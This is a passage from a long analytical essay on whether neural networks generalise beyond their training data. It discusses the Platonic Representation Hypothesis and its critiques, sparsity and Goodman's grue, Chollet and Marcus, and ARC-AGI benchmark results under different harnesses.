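Rocha and colleagues argue much more broadly that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the function it computes is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, a condition they call exactness. By this standard, more data can improve a ReLU network's approximation of x² but can never make the network exact.

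The condition is too strong for classification, where only the final label has to be right. Suppose the task is to say whether x² is greater than 4. The network that outputs 51 at x = 10 is wrong by 49, but 51 is greater than 4, so the label is correct. It stays correct for every larger x. Rocha and colleagues distinguish exactness from accuracy and accept that an inexact model can be highly accurate. But their main claim is close to a definition if "generalises" means computing the exact function, and the example refutes it if "generalises" means giving the right label.

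Their account is more convincing for tasks that require a precise number or use one approximate result to compute another. In these tasks, small errors can grow, and a good fit in the training range does not ensure accuracy outside it.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Image classifiers often behave differently from the network that learned x². In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant, close to the best prediction that does not depend on the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. If 60 per cent of the training images were cats, 30 per cent dogs and 10 per cent ships, the probabilities would tend towards 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

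The trend appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues traced it to a mismatch between unusual inputs and the weights. The weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions that matter for training images. The features of rotated or noisy images lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. If the feature vector h shrinks towards zero, the scores Wh + b approach the bias b, which is the same for every image. The constants in the trained networks produced an output close to each class's share of the training data.

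Kang and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 model a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the labels kept naming classes, because no training image had "abstain" as its correct answer.

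The drift towards the class shares has exceptions, including adversarial examples, and Kang and colleagues do not yet know which changes in the data produce it. It also differs from the linear extrapolation of the network that learned x². Rocha and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the fact that probabilities, unlike that network's outputs, cannot grow without limit. But this doesn't explain why the probabilities approach the class shares, since the largest probability could approach 1 instead. For example, multiplying all the pixel values of an image by an ever larger factor eventually makes the scores of a ReLU network without normalisation grow linearly. The gap between the two highest scores then usually grows too, which pushes the largest probability towards 1.

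The direction in which an input differs from the training data probably matters more than the distance. Scaling up the pixel values strengthens whatever signal the weights already pick up, whereas adding noise or rotating an image moves it into directions that contribute little to the output. A classifier can therefore become very confident or very unsure far from its training data, depending on how the new inputs differ.

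### One pixel that never changed

Even a small change in the input can leave unclear what a network should do. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. The network might have learned to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, or it might have learned to do this when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training image, but they give opposite answers for every photograph in which that pixel is yellow.

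Both rules have the same error on photographs with a red pixel, so neither more of these photographs nor a bound on in-distribution error can distinguish between them. The choice has to depend on something else, such as new data in which the pixel varies, an assumption that the pixel is irrelevant, or a training procedure that favours one rule over the other.

The obvious preference for the simpler rule is open to Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1946 with the invented colour "grue". In Aaronson and colleagues' version, grue means green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "Green" is the simpler description to English speakers, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have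 to define green as grue until the start of 2030 and bleen afterwards.

Aaronson and colleagues propose breaking the tie with sparsity, a preference for rules that use few features. They assume the learner receives the world already divided into features. If one feature records whether a stone is an emerald and another records the date, "emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two.

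They prove a guarantee for rules that use at most k of n features. Suppose the true rule is one of these and the learner has enough training examples. Then, with high probability, every such rule that fits the training data also has low error on a new distribution, provided that the features used by that rule and the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features may change in any way. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to V + k log n, where V measures how flexible the rules are once the k features are fixed. Irrelevant features add little to this number, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

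The condition must cover the features of both rules. If the true rule uses only "cat or dog" and the learned rule also uses the pixel, turning the pixel yellow violates the condition, and the learned rule can be wrong every time. The theorem therefore explains when a rule that ignores the pixel will transfer, but it does not show that training will find that rule.

How well sparsity distinguishes the two rules also depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are pixels, a rule for recognising cats may need thousands of them, and reversing its answer when the corner pixel changes adds at most one more, so sparsity hardly distinguishes the rules. It does so clearly only if "cat" is already a single feature, which is what an image network has to learn. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by also considering rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, which need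 not line up with the chosen axes. A learner still has to turn pixels into something like "cat", however, and the bound on the number of examples for these rules grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

Sparsity can even favour a shortcut. If the colour of the grass predicts "cow" as well as five features of the animal do, the sparser rule uses the grass. The theorem gives no guarantee for a cow on a beach, because the joint distribution of grass and animal has changed. Gradient descent also does not reliably ignore inputs that never vary, as the feature contamination example showed.

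To illustrate their proposal, Aaronson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on census data from California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. A penalty on the size of the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns each classifier used. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with both income groups weighted equally.

| Columns used | New people in California | People in Texas |
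|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 701 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in California was almost the same with 102 columns as with 702, but accuracy in Texas was more than 9 points higher with 102. Aaronson and colleagues describe this only as an association between sparsity and success under changed conditions. Between the last two rows, accuracy in Texas fell by 1.7 points although the number of columns hardly changed. The penalty was 20 times weaker in the last row, which allowed larger weights, so some of the benefit credited to using fewer features may come from keeping the weights small.

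## Whether different networks learn the same structure

Whether a rule uses few features depends on how the network divides the world into features, and two networks may do this differently. If networks with different designs and different training data arrive at the same groups, those groups probably reflect structure in the world and not just in one dataset or training run, so they would be more likely to remain useful on new data. Agreement doesn't prove this, because different networks can also learn the same shortcut.

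### Thingspace and natural abstractions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described the idea informally in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). Thingspace is an imaginary space with one axis for every property, such as mass, colour or number of legs, and every object is a point in it. The points form clusters because, for example, things with feathers usually also have beaks and lay eggs. On this view, a word such as "bird" refers to a cluster, and a dictionary definition only helps people find it. Someone who sees that an animal has feathers and a beak can guess its other properties. As with images, the clusters depend on the choice of axes and the weight given to each.

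In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more specific proposal, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost all of its effects on them from just a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth claims that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones.

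Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They argue that Wentworth's theorems prove much less than he claims. In particular, no theorem showed that different learners settle on the same summaries, and there was little experimental evidence.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a version that researchers can test on trained networks. It proposes that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, their feature spaces converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produces both.

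Two networks rarely have the same features, or even the same number of them, so their feature vectors cannot be compared directly. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each item, they find the k nearest neighbours in each network's feature space and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this share over all items.

Suppose an image network and a language network each place five things on a line, one from photographs and the other from captions. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

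| | Position from photograph | Position from caption | Nearest two, photographs | Nearest two, captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | 7 | dog, cat | car, truck | 0 |
| car | 7 | 10 | truck, horse | truck, horse | 2 |
| truck | 9 | 11 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. They differ only in the horse's neighbours, which are animals in the image network and means of transport in the language network. The score should be compared with the average for two unrelated networks, which is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5.

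### What Huh and colleagues found

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10, and counted how many of 19 classification tasks each network could solve with a linear probe. Networks that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. However, many of the 78 were trained on synthetic images, so the weaker networks may have differed partly because their training images did.

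Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision transformers and the captions to language models from three families. For each pair of networks, they kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

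They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks:** fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- **Capacity:** if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it and to find it.
- **Simplicity bias:** among the representations that fit the data, training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this preference is stronger in larger networks.

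They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with features whose inner products equal, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If cows and grass each appear in a tenth of scenes and appear together in a twentieth, the ratio is 5 and the logarithm is about 1.6. If photographs and descriptions both record every scene without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, so both kinds of network learn the same geometry. The example also shows how networks could agree on a shortcut, since the link between cows and grass would be in both.

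Real photographs and captions leave out information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and Huh and colleagues accept that networks cannot converge completely if their inputs contain different information. Photographs and text do share information about colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and arranged 20 colour words by their embeddings in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched one based on how people perceive colours.

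### How width and depth inflate agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures show agreement between networks where there is none. Their main example is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairs of items at once. For each network, researchers fill a table with the similarity (inner product) of each pair of items and subtract the averages. They then score the match between the two networks' tables from 0 to 1.

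Each item is very similar to itself, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal, and these numbers match regardless of what the networks have learned. If the features are random noise, with d features for each of n items, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.06 if they had 64 features each and 0.8 if they had 4,096. Larger networks usually have more features, so their CKA rises even if they have learned nothing in common. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the number of features.

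Depth inflates both measures because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, even if all the scores are due to chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then calculate the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. A real score s above the threshold becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), and anything below it becomes zero. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.8 would fall to 0.25, whereas a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only to about 0.14.

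Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

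The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for local agreement. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a global trend. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 when shuffled data would give 0.1, and another pair scores 0.6 when shuffled data would also give 0.6. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score are both 0.6, so the corrected score is zero, even though the first pair scores far above chance.

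### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing the neighbour score with CKA. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are close, while CKA is global and depends on how similar items are. When the two give different results, the reason could be the scale or the kind of information. The paper therefore tests both kinds of information at both scales.

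Their global measure without distances compares the two networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In the example with five things on a line, both trees link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to truck. They therefore overlap completely, even though the links have lengths 1, 2, 4 and 2 for the photographs and 2, 5, 3 and 1 for the captions.

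To take distances into account, You and colleagues put both spaces on a common scale, then give each shared link a weight that falls as the difference between its lengths in the two spaces grows. A parameter τ controls how strict this weighting is. The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent and how much of the average corrected score remained for the same 204 pairs of networks.

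| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one space | Neighbour score remaining, % | Tree score remaining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Without the distance requirement, larger models generally agreed more on both neighbours and trees, even after the correction for width and depth. This trend flattened for both as the requirement became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on local and global relations between items, but much less on distances.

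The falling percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of 10 per cent counts as no agreement. The flattening of the trend is better evidence, because a stricter standard lowers every score but does not necessarily remove the advantage of larger models.

The claim about global structure is less secure. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours, because each item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the spanning tree. Such links make up three of the four in each tree in the five-item example, and at least half in any tree. You et al. found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and the neighbour score, as one would expect if both measured largely the same thing.

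### Coarse groups and fine detail

Even the agreement between neighbours may be less local than it seems, because the collection is small. With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and the closest match for a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the image network, but a caption about the same model for the language network.

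Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. With k = 10, the score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the agreement between images and text stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

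A test on ImageNet supports only part of this. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write long captions for the images, then measured how similarly the networks ranked the distances between pairs of images. Agreement between image and text networks was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between image networks. Within single classes, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent. This does not suggest that the networks disagree most about the finest details.

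They also tested whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not follow the line that fitted the older ones, and their agreement with image networks levelled off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reply in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions affect the result. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and general knowledge was 0.66 when they used detailed captions written by people, 0.59 when they cut those captions to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 when they used the Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

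With good captions, the neighbour score between image and language networks exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, so they measured the same coarse agreement as the original study. Their results don't contradict Koepke and colleagues' finding that this agreement breaks down in larger collections.

To find the same groups, networks only need to agree coarsely. Two networks can both separate cars from horses without agreeing on which two photographs of cars are most alike. There is good evidence for this coarse agreement, but it does not establish that networks share one common representation of reality.

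Some evidence also concerns how networks use their features. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a layer's features that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, the directions in language models mostly matched those in vision models. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The model then named the corresponding object in that region. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the added direction changed what the model did. However, the model also handles text, so the result does not independently show what a network would learn from images alone.

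### The same output from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues challenge the assumption that good performance implies good internal structure. They study very small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Because the inputs are only pixel positions, each hidden neuron's response to every possible input can also be shown as a picture, so researchers can see exactly how a network builds its output.

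Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights and connections of the networks that generated them. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using stochastic gradient descent, to draw the same skull.

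The two networks produced effectively identical pictures of a skull but had different internal structures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing certain individual weights opened the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

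Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because the network computes one regularity in several separate places, and entangled, because changes that ought to be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

Two networks can compute the same function but have different internal structure. For example, one tiny network computes 2|x| and another computes 2 max(0, x) + 2 max(0, −x), which are equal for every x. Changing the 2 in the first network to 3 keeps the output symmetric, but changing the first 2 in the second network to 3 makes the output 3x for positive x and leaves it at 2|x| for negative x. In the first network's hidden features, x = 1 and x = −1 are the same point, while in the second's, x = 1 is closer to x = 2 than to x = −1.

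The skull networks show that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ internally. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and with ReLU networks, and it remained when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. They do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations.

It is unclear how much this implies about large models. Picbreeder's visitors repeatedly chose among altered copies of a picture, which favours networks that still draw something recognisable after a change. The trained network had only one picture to match, and every pixel was in its training data, so learning the symmetry would have helped little. A large model has to handle far more inputs than it can store separately. If Huh and colleagues' argument about many tasks is right, this should push it towards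 reusing what it has learned.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from a larger model, the 2020 language model GPT-3. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in three other trials it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects, though six trials on an old model are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may disappear as models grow, but argue that the underlying fractures could remain. If so, only tests of a model's internals could reveal them.

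### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks may also learn similar structure because developers often train large models on overlapping collections of data from the web. Koepke and colleagues therefore consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that networks were more similar when they shared more training data or tasks, and that the effect was strongest when both overlapped.

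Architecture is another possible cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had higher CKA than trained ones. Width may explain part of this. Untrained networks given the same text can also agree because each preserves some of the similarities in that text. This cannot explain agreement between a network given photographs and one given captions, because their raw inputs have nothing in common. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models of one type than between them and a model of another type, although the neighbour score did not separate the groups. It suggests that the agreement among most of its models reflects shared training data more than a universal abstraction, but leaves the question open.

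Separating these explanations requires networks whose training data do not overlap. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), with one network trained on ImageNet and another on photographs of places. They joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a simple learned connection, and the combined network still performed well. Shared labels cannot explain this, because one network had learned to name objects and the other scenes. However, people chose what to photograph in both collections, so the networks may have learned those people's habits as well as what the world looks like. The early layers were also more interchangeable than the later ones, whereas clusters for individual classes formed only in the late layers of the ImageNet network that Doimo studied.

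## The argument from learned clusters to broad generality

If very different networks find roughly the same groups in the world, it is tempting to conclude that a network which has found them can handle almost anything. Spelled out, this argument has four premises:

1. Natural data are clustered.
2. Training finds those clusters.
3. The clusters that training finds belong to the world and not only to the dataset.
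4. Unfamiliar situations are made of the same clusters.

The conclusion is that a network that has learned the clusters in its training data will generalise broadly, handling kinds of tasks and situations absent from that data.

This argument is a reconstruction, and people who defend one part of it need not accept the rest. Yudkowsky's thingspace is an informal version of the first premise. Papyan and colleagues' work on neural collapse supports the second. Huh and colleagues defend a version of the third for trained networks, and Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends it to learners in general. The fourth is usually unstated, but anyone who expects general competence to follow from good representations must assume something like it.

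The first premise is fairly well supported, since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels and some collections of images seem to fall into separate pieces. The second holds for training data, but networks can also separate randomly labelled classes, and they may use a shortcut to separate real ones. The third has some support because image and language networks agree on broad groups, but they agree much less on distances, and overlapping training data may explain some of the agreement.

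### Familiar parts and unfamiliar wholes

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what counts as a cluster. If a cluster is a group of whole inputs, such as photographs of dogs, the premise often fails, as it did when CLIP models trained only on photographs had to recognise drawings. If a cluster is a basic concept, such as an object, a colour or a movement, the premise is much more plausible, because people can describe almost any scene by combining such concepts. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because recognising the parts of a situation is different from working out how they fit together.

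Suppose a puzzle changes a picture by applying five operations in a row, and a network can recognise each of the 20 operations the puzzle might use. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, and identifying the right one takes solved examples as well as the network's clusters. If each example rules out all but a thousandth of the wrong sequences, two examples leave about three of them, and a third example will usually rule those out. The system must still search for the sequence that fits the examples, which it can't do just by assigning each picture to its nearest cluster.

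If we call a situation familiar whenever a network turns out to handle it, the fourth premise becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Chollet and Marcus

François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, accepts much of the first half of the argument but rejects its conclusion. *The limitations of deep learning*, his May 2017 post on the Keras blog, compares a network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. The ball is the manifold of input data, and each layer makes one small, continuous movement. Such a network can learn to map one manifold to another, but only if the training examples sample both densely.

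Chollet called the result local generalisation, because the mapping stops making sense once inputs differ even slightly from the training data. He contrasted it with extreme generalisation, the human ability to adapt to new situations with little or no new data. In his example of landing a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

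*On the Measure of Intelligence*, published two years later, places broad generalisation between these extremes and proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. They have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, since enough training can often produce one.

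The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks generalise among examples like those they trained on but fail outside that range. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. Given an odd number, the network still writes 0 at the end, whereas most people would copy the 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The input for the last digit is always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never change, and the network learns to output 0 for that digit every time.

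The rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the training data equally well, just as two rules did for the photographs with one red pixel. Marcus's example shows that standard networks lack the human preference for the first rule in this case, but not that they would still lack it after training on many other tasks in which copying is the right answer.

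### Programming, from 2017 to now

In the 2017 post, Chollet also wrote that nobody could train a deep learning model to write a program from a product description, even with millions of descriptions and the matching source code. That has since turned out to be wrong. He said programming, long-term planning and scientific reasoning were out of reach for deep learning "no matter how much data you throw at them".

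In 2025, AI systems solved every problem in the ICPC, an international programming contest, and performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are now ordinary commercial products.

Chollet's argument from continuous maps overlooked what happens when a network runs repeatedly. A language model classifies the text so far by its next token, and the chosen token becomes part of the next input. Each choice is discrete, and the loop can continue for thousands of steps, so the whole process is not one smooth transformation of a manifold. The model can also write down a partial result and use it later, as people do in long division. In 2017, Chollet suggested that computer programs would be a better basis for reasoning than geometric maps. He and his co-authors now interpret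 a chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, as a program in natural language.

Chollet's remaining scepticism is narrower. He and his colleagues hold that current systems reason reliably when the training data cover the subject well enough and there is an automatic way to check answers. They argue that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject in the same way.

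### Making the unfamiliar familiar

One reply to the sceptics is that developers can keep adding data until little remains unfamiliar to the network. This worked for CLIP, which recognises drawings largely because its training data contain millions of them. A user who only wants drawings recognised has no reason to care whether the network generalised to them or was trained on many.

Once developers add drawings to the training data, success on drawings is in-distribution generalisation, which is not evidence about performance on tasks that the data still leave out. The reply also depends on what developers have to sample. They can't collect every combination of attributes, but they might be able to collect every step used to build longer solutions.

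The other reply is that systems built on next-token classifiers already do things that critics had cited as impossible. This refutes the claim that a system cannot program or plan because "it is only a classifier". But it supports the four-premise argument only if the learned clusters explain the success, and the best-documented cases involve much more than learned clusters.

### Puzzles that grant the fourth premise

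Chollet published the first of his ARC-AGI puzzle sets in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle follows a different rule, but the puzzles require only concepts that children learn very early, such as objects, symmetry and small numbers. Every part is familiar and only the combination is new, so in effect the designers grant the fourth premise and test the inference. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97 and 98 per cent of them.

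Language models that answered directly did badly on these puzzles for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the latest models of this kind were still doing badly in March 2026. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning), did much better. By November 2026, several had scored 98.5 per cent on the first set, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

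This looks like the search that was missing from the example with 20 operations. Systems improved once they could propose a rule, test it on the examples and try again, as recognising objects and symmetries was not enough. But the foundation suspects that part of the gain came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After millions of such puzzles, few in the private test would be far from something the model had seen. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, correctly matching 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but not that it had trained on enough of them to explain its score.

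Another result counts against using these puzzles as evidence for learned clusters at all. CompressARC, one of the entries that Chollet and colleagues describe, is a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights on each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, to find a short description of it. It solves 20 per cent of the first set's evaluation puzzles. That is far below the best language models, but CompressARC had no natural data from which to learn clusters.

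### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated aim. The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. As a check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs.

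The score depends on how many actions a player needs. At the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level was the human number of actions divided by the AI's, then squared, with a maximum of 1. A system that took 100 actions where a person took 10 would score 1 per cent on that level, so a system can score low even on levels it completes.

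In spring 2026, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can continue from them. Chollet explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he accepts such features if they are available to all users and were not made for the benchmark.

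ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores for different settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter harness, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Newer models have done as well. The ARC Prize list for November 2026 has GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list omits the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter.

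With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. This is an easier standard than the one used at the launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, the foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions.

ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim it is artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has none of these. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

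### What the game scores imply about clusters

Astra is the same trained network in both columns of the table, so it has the same learned features in each. Yet at low effort its score differs by 80 points between the harnesses, which differ in how much of its earlier reasoning it can use. Good features may well be necessary for the higher score, but they cannot be sufficient, because the model had them in both cases.

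In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code, so the score measures the model and its tools together. It wrote search algorithms and parsers for the game board. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find a path and another to predict the patrols.

The scores also don't measure efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because they count the actions a system takes in a new game but not its internal computation or anything it did in training. A model that had practised on a million similar games could therefore look like a fast learner. So could the program with 50 million practice games, if someone only watched it learn a close variant.

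Some evidence suggests that such practice matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show what training data Anthropic used.

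The smaller models on the ARC Prize list show a similar gap. Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5 per cent on the first puzzle set and 81.7 per cent on the harder second set, but 2.6 per cent on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5, 78.1 and 5.8 per cent on the same three tests. Part of the drop comes from the harsher scoring of the games, which also require exploration and memory, unlike the grids. Still, these models are evidently good at inferring new rules from grids without being good at it in games. The largest models are good at both, but their developers have published too little about the training data to show how new the games were to the models.

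### Controlled tests with known training data

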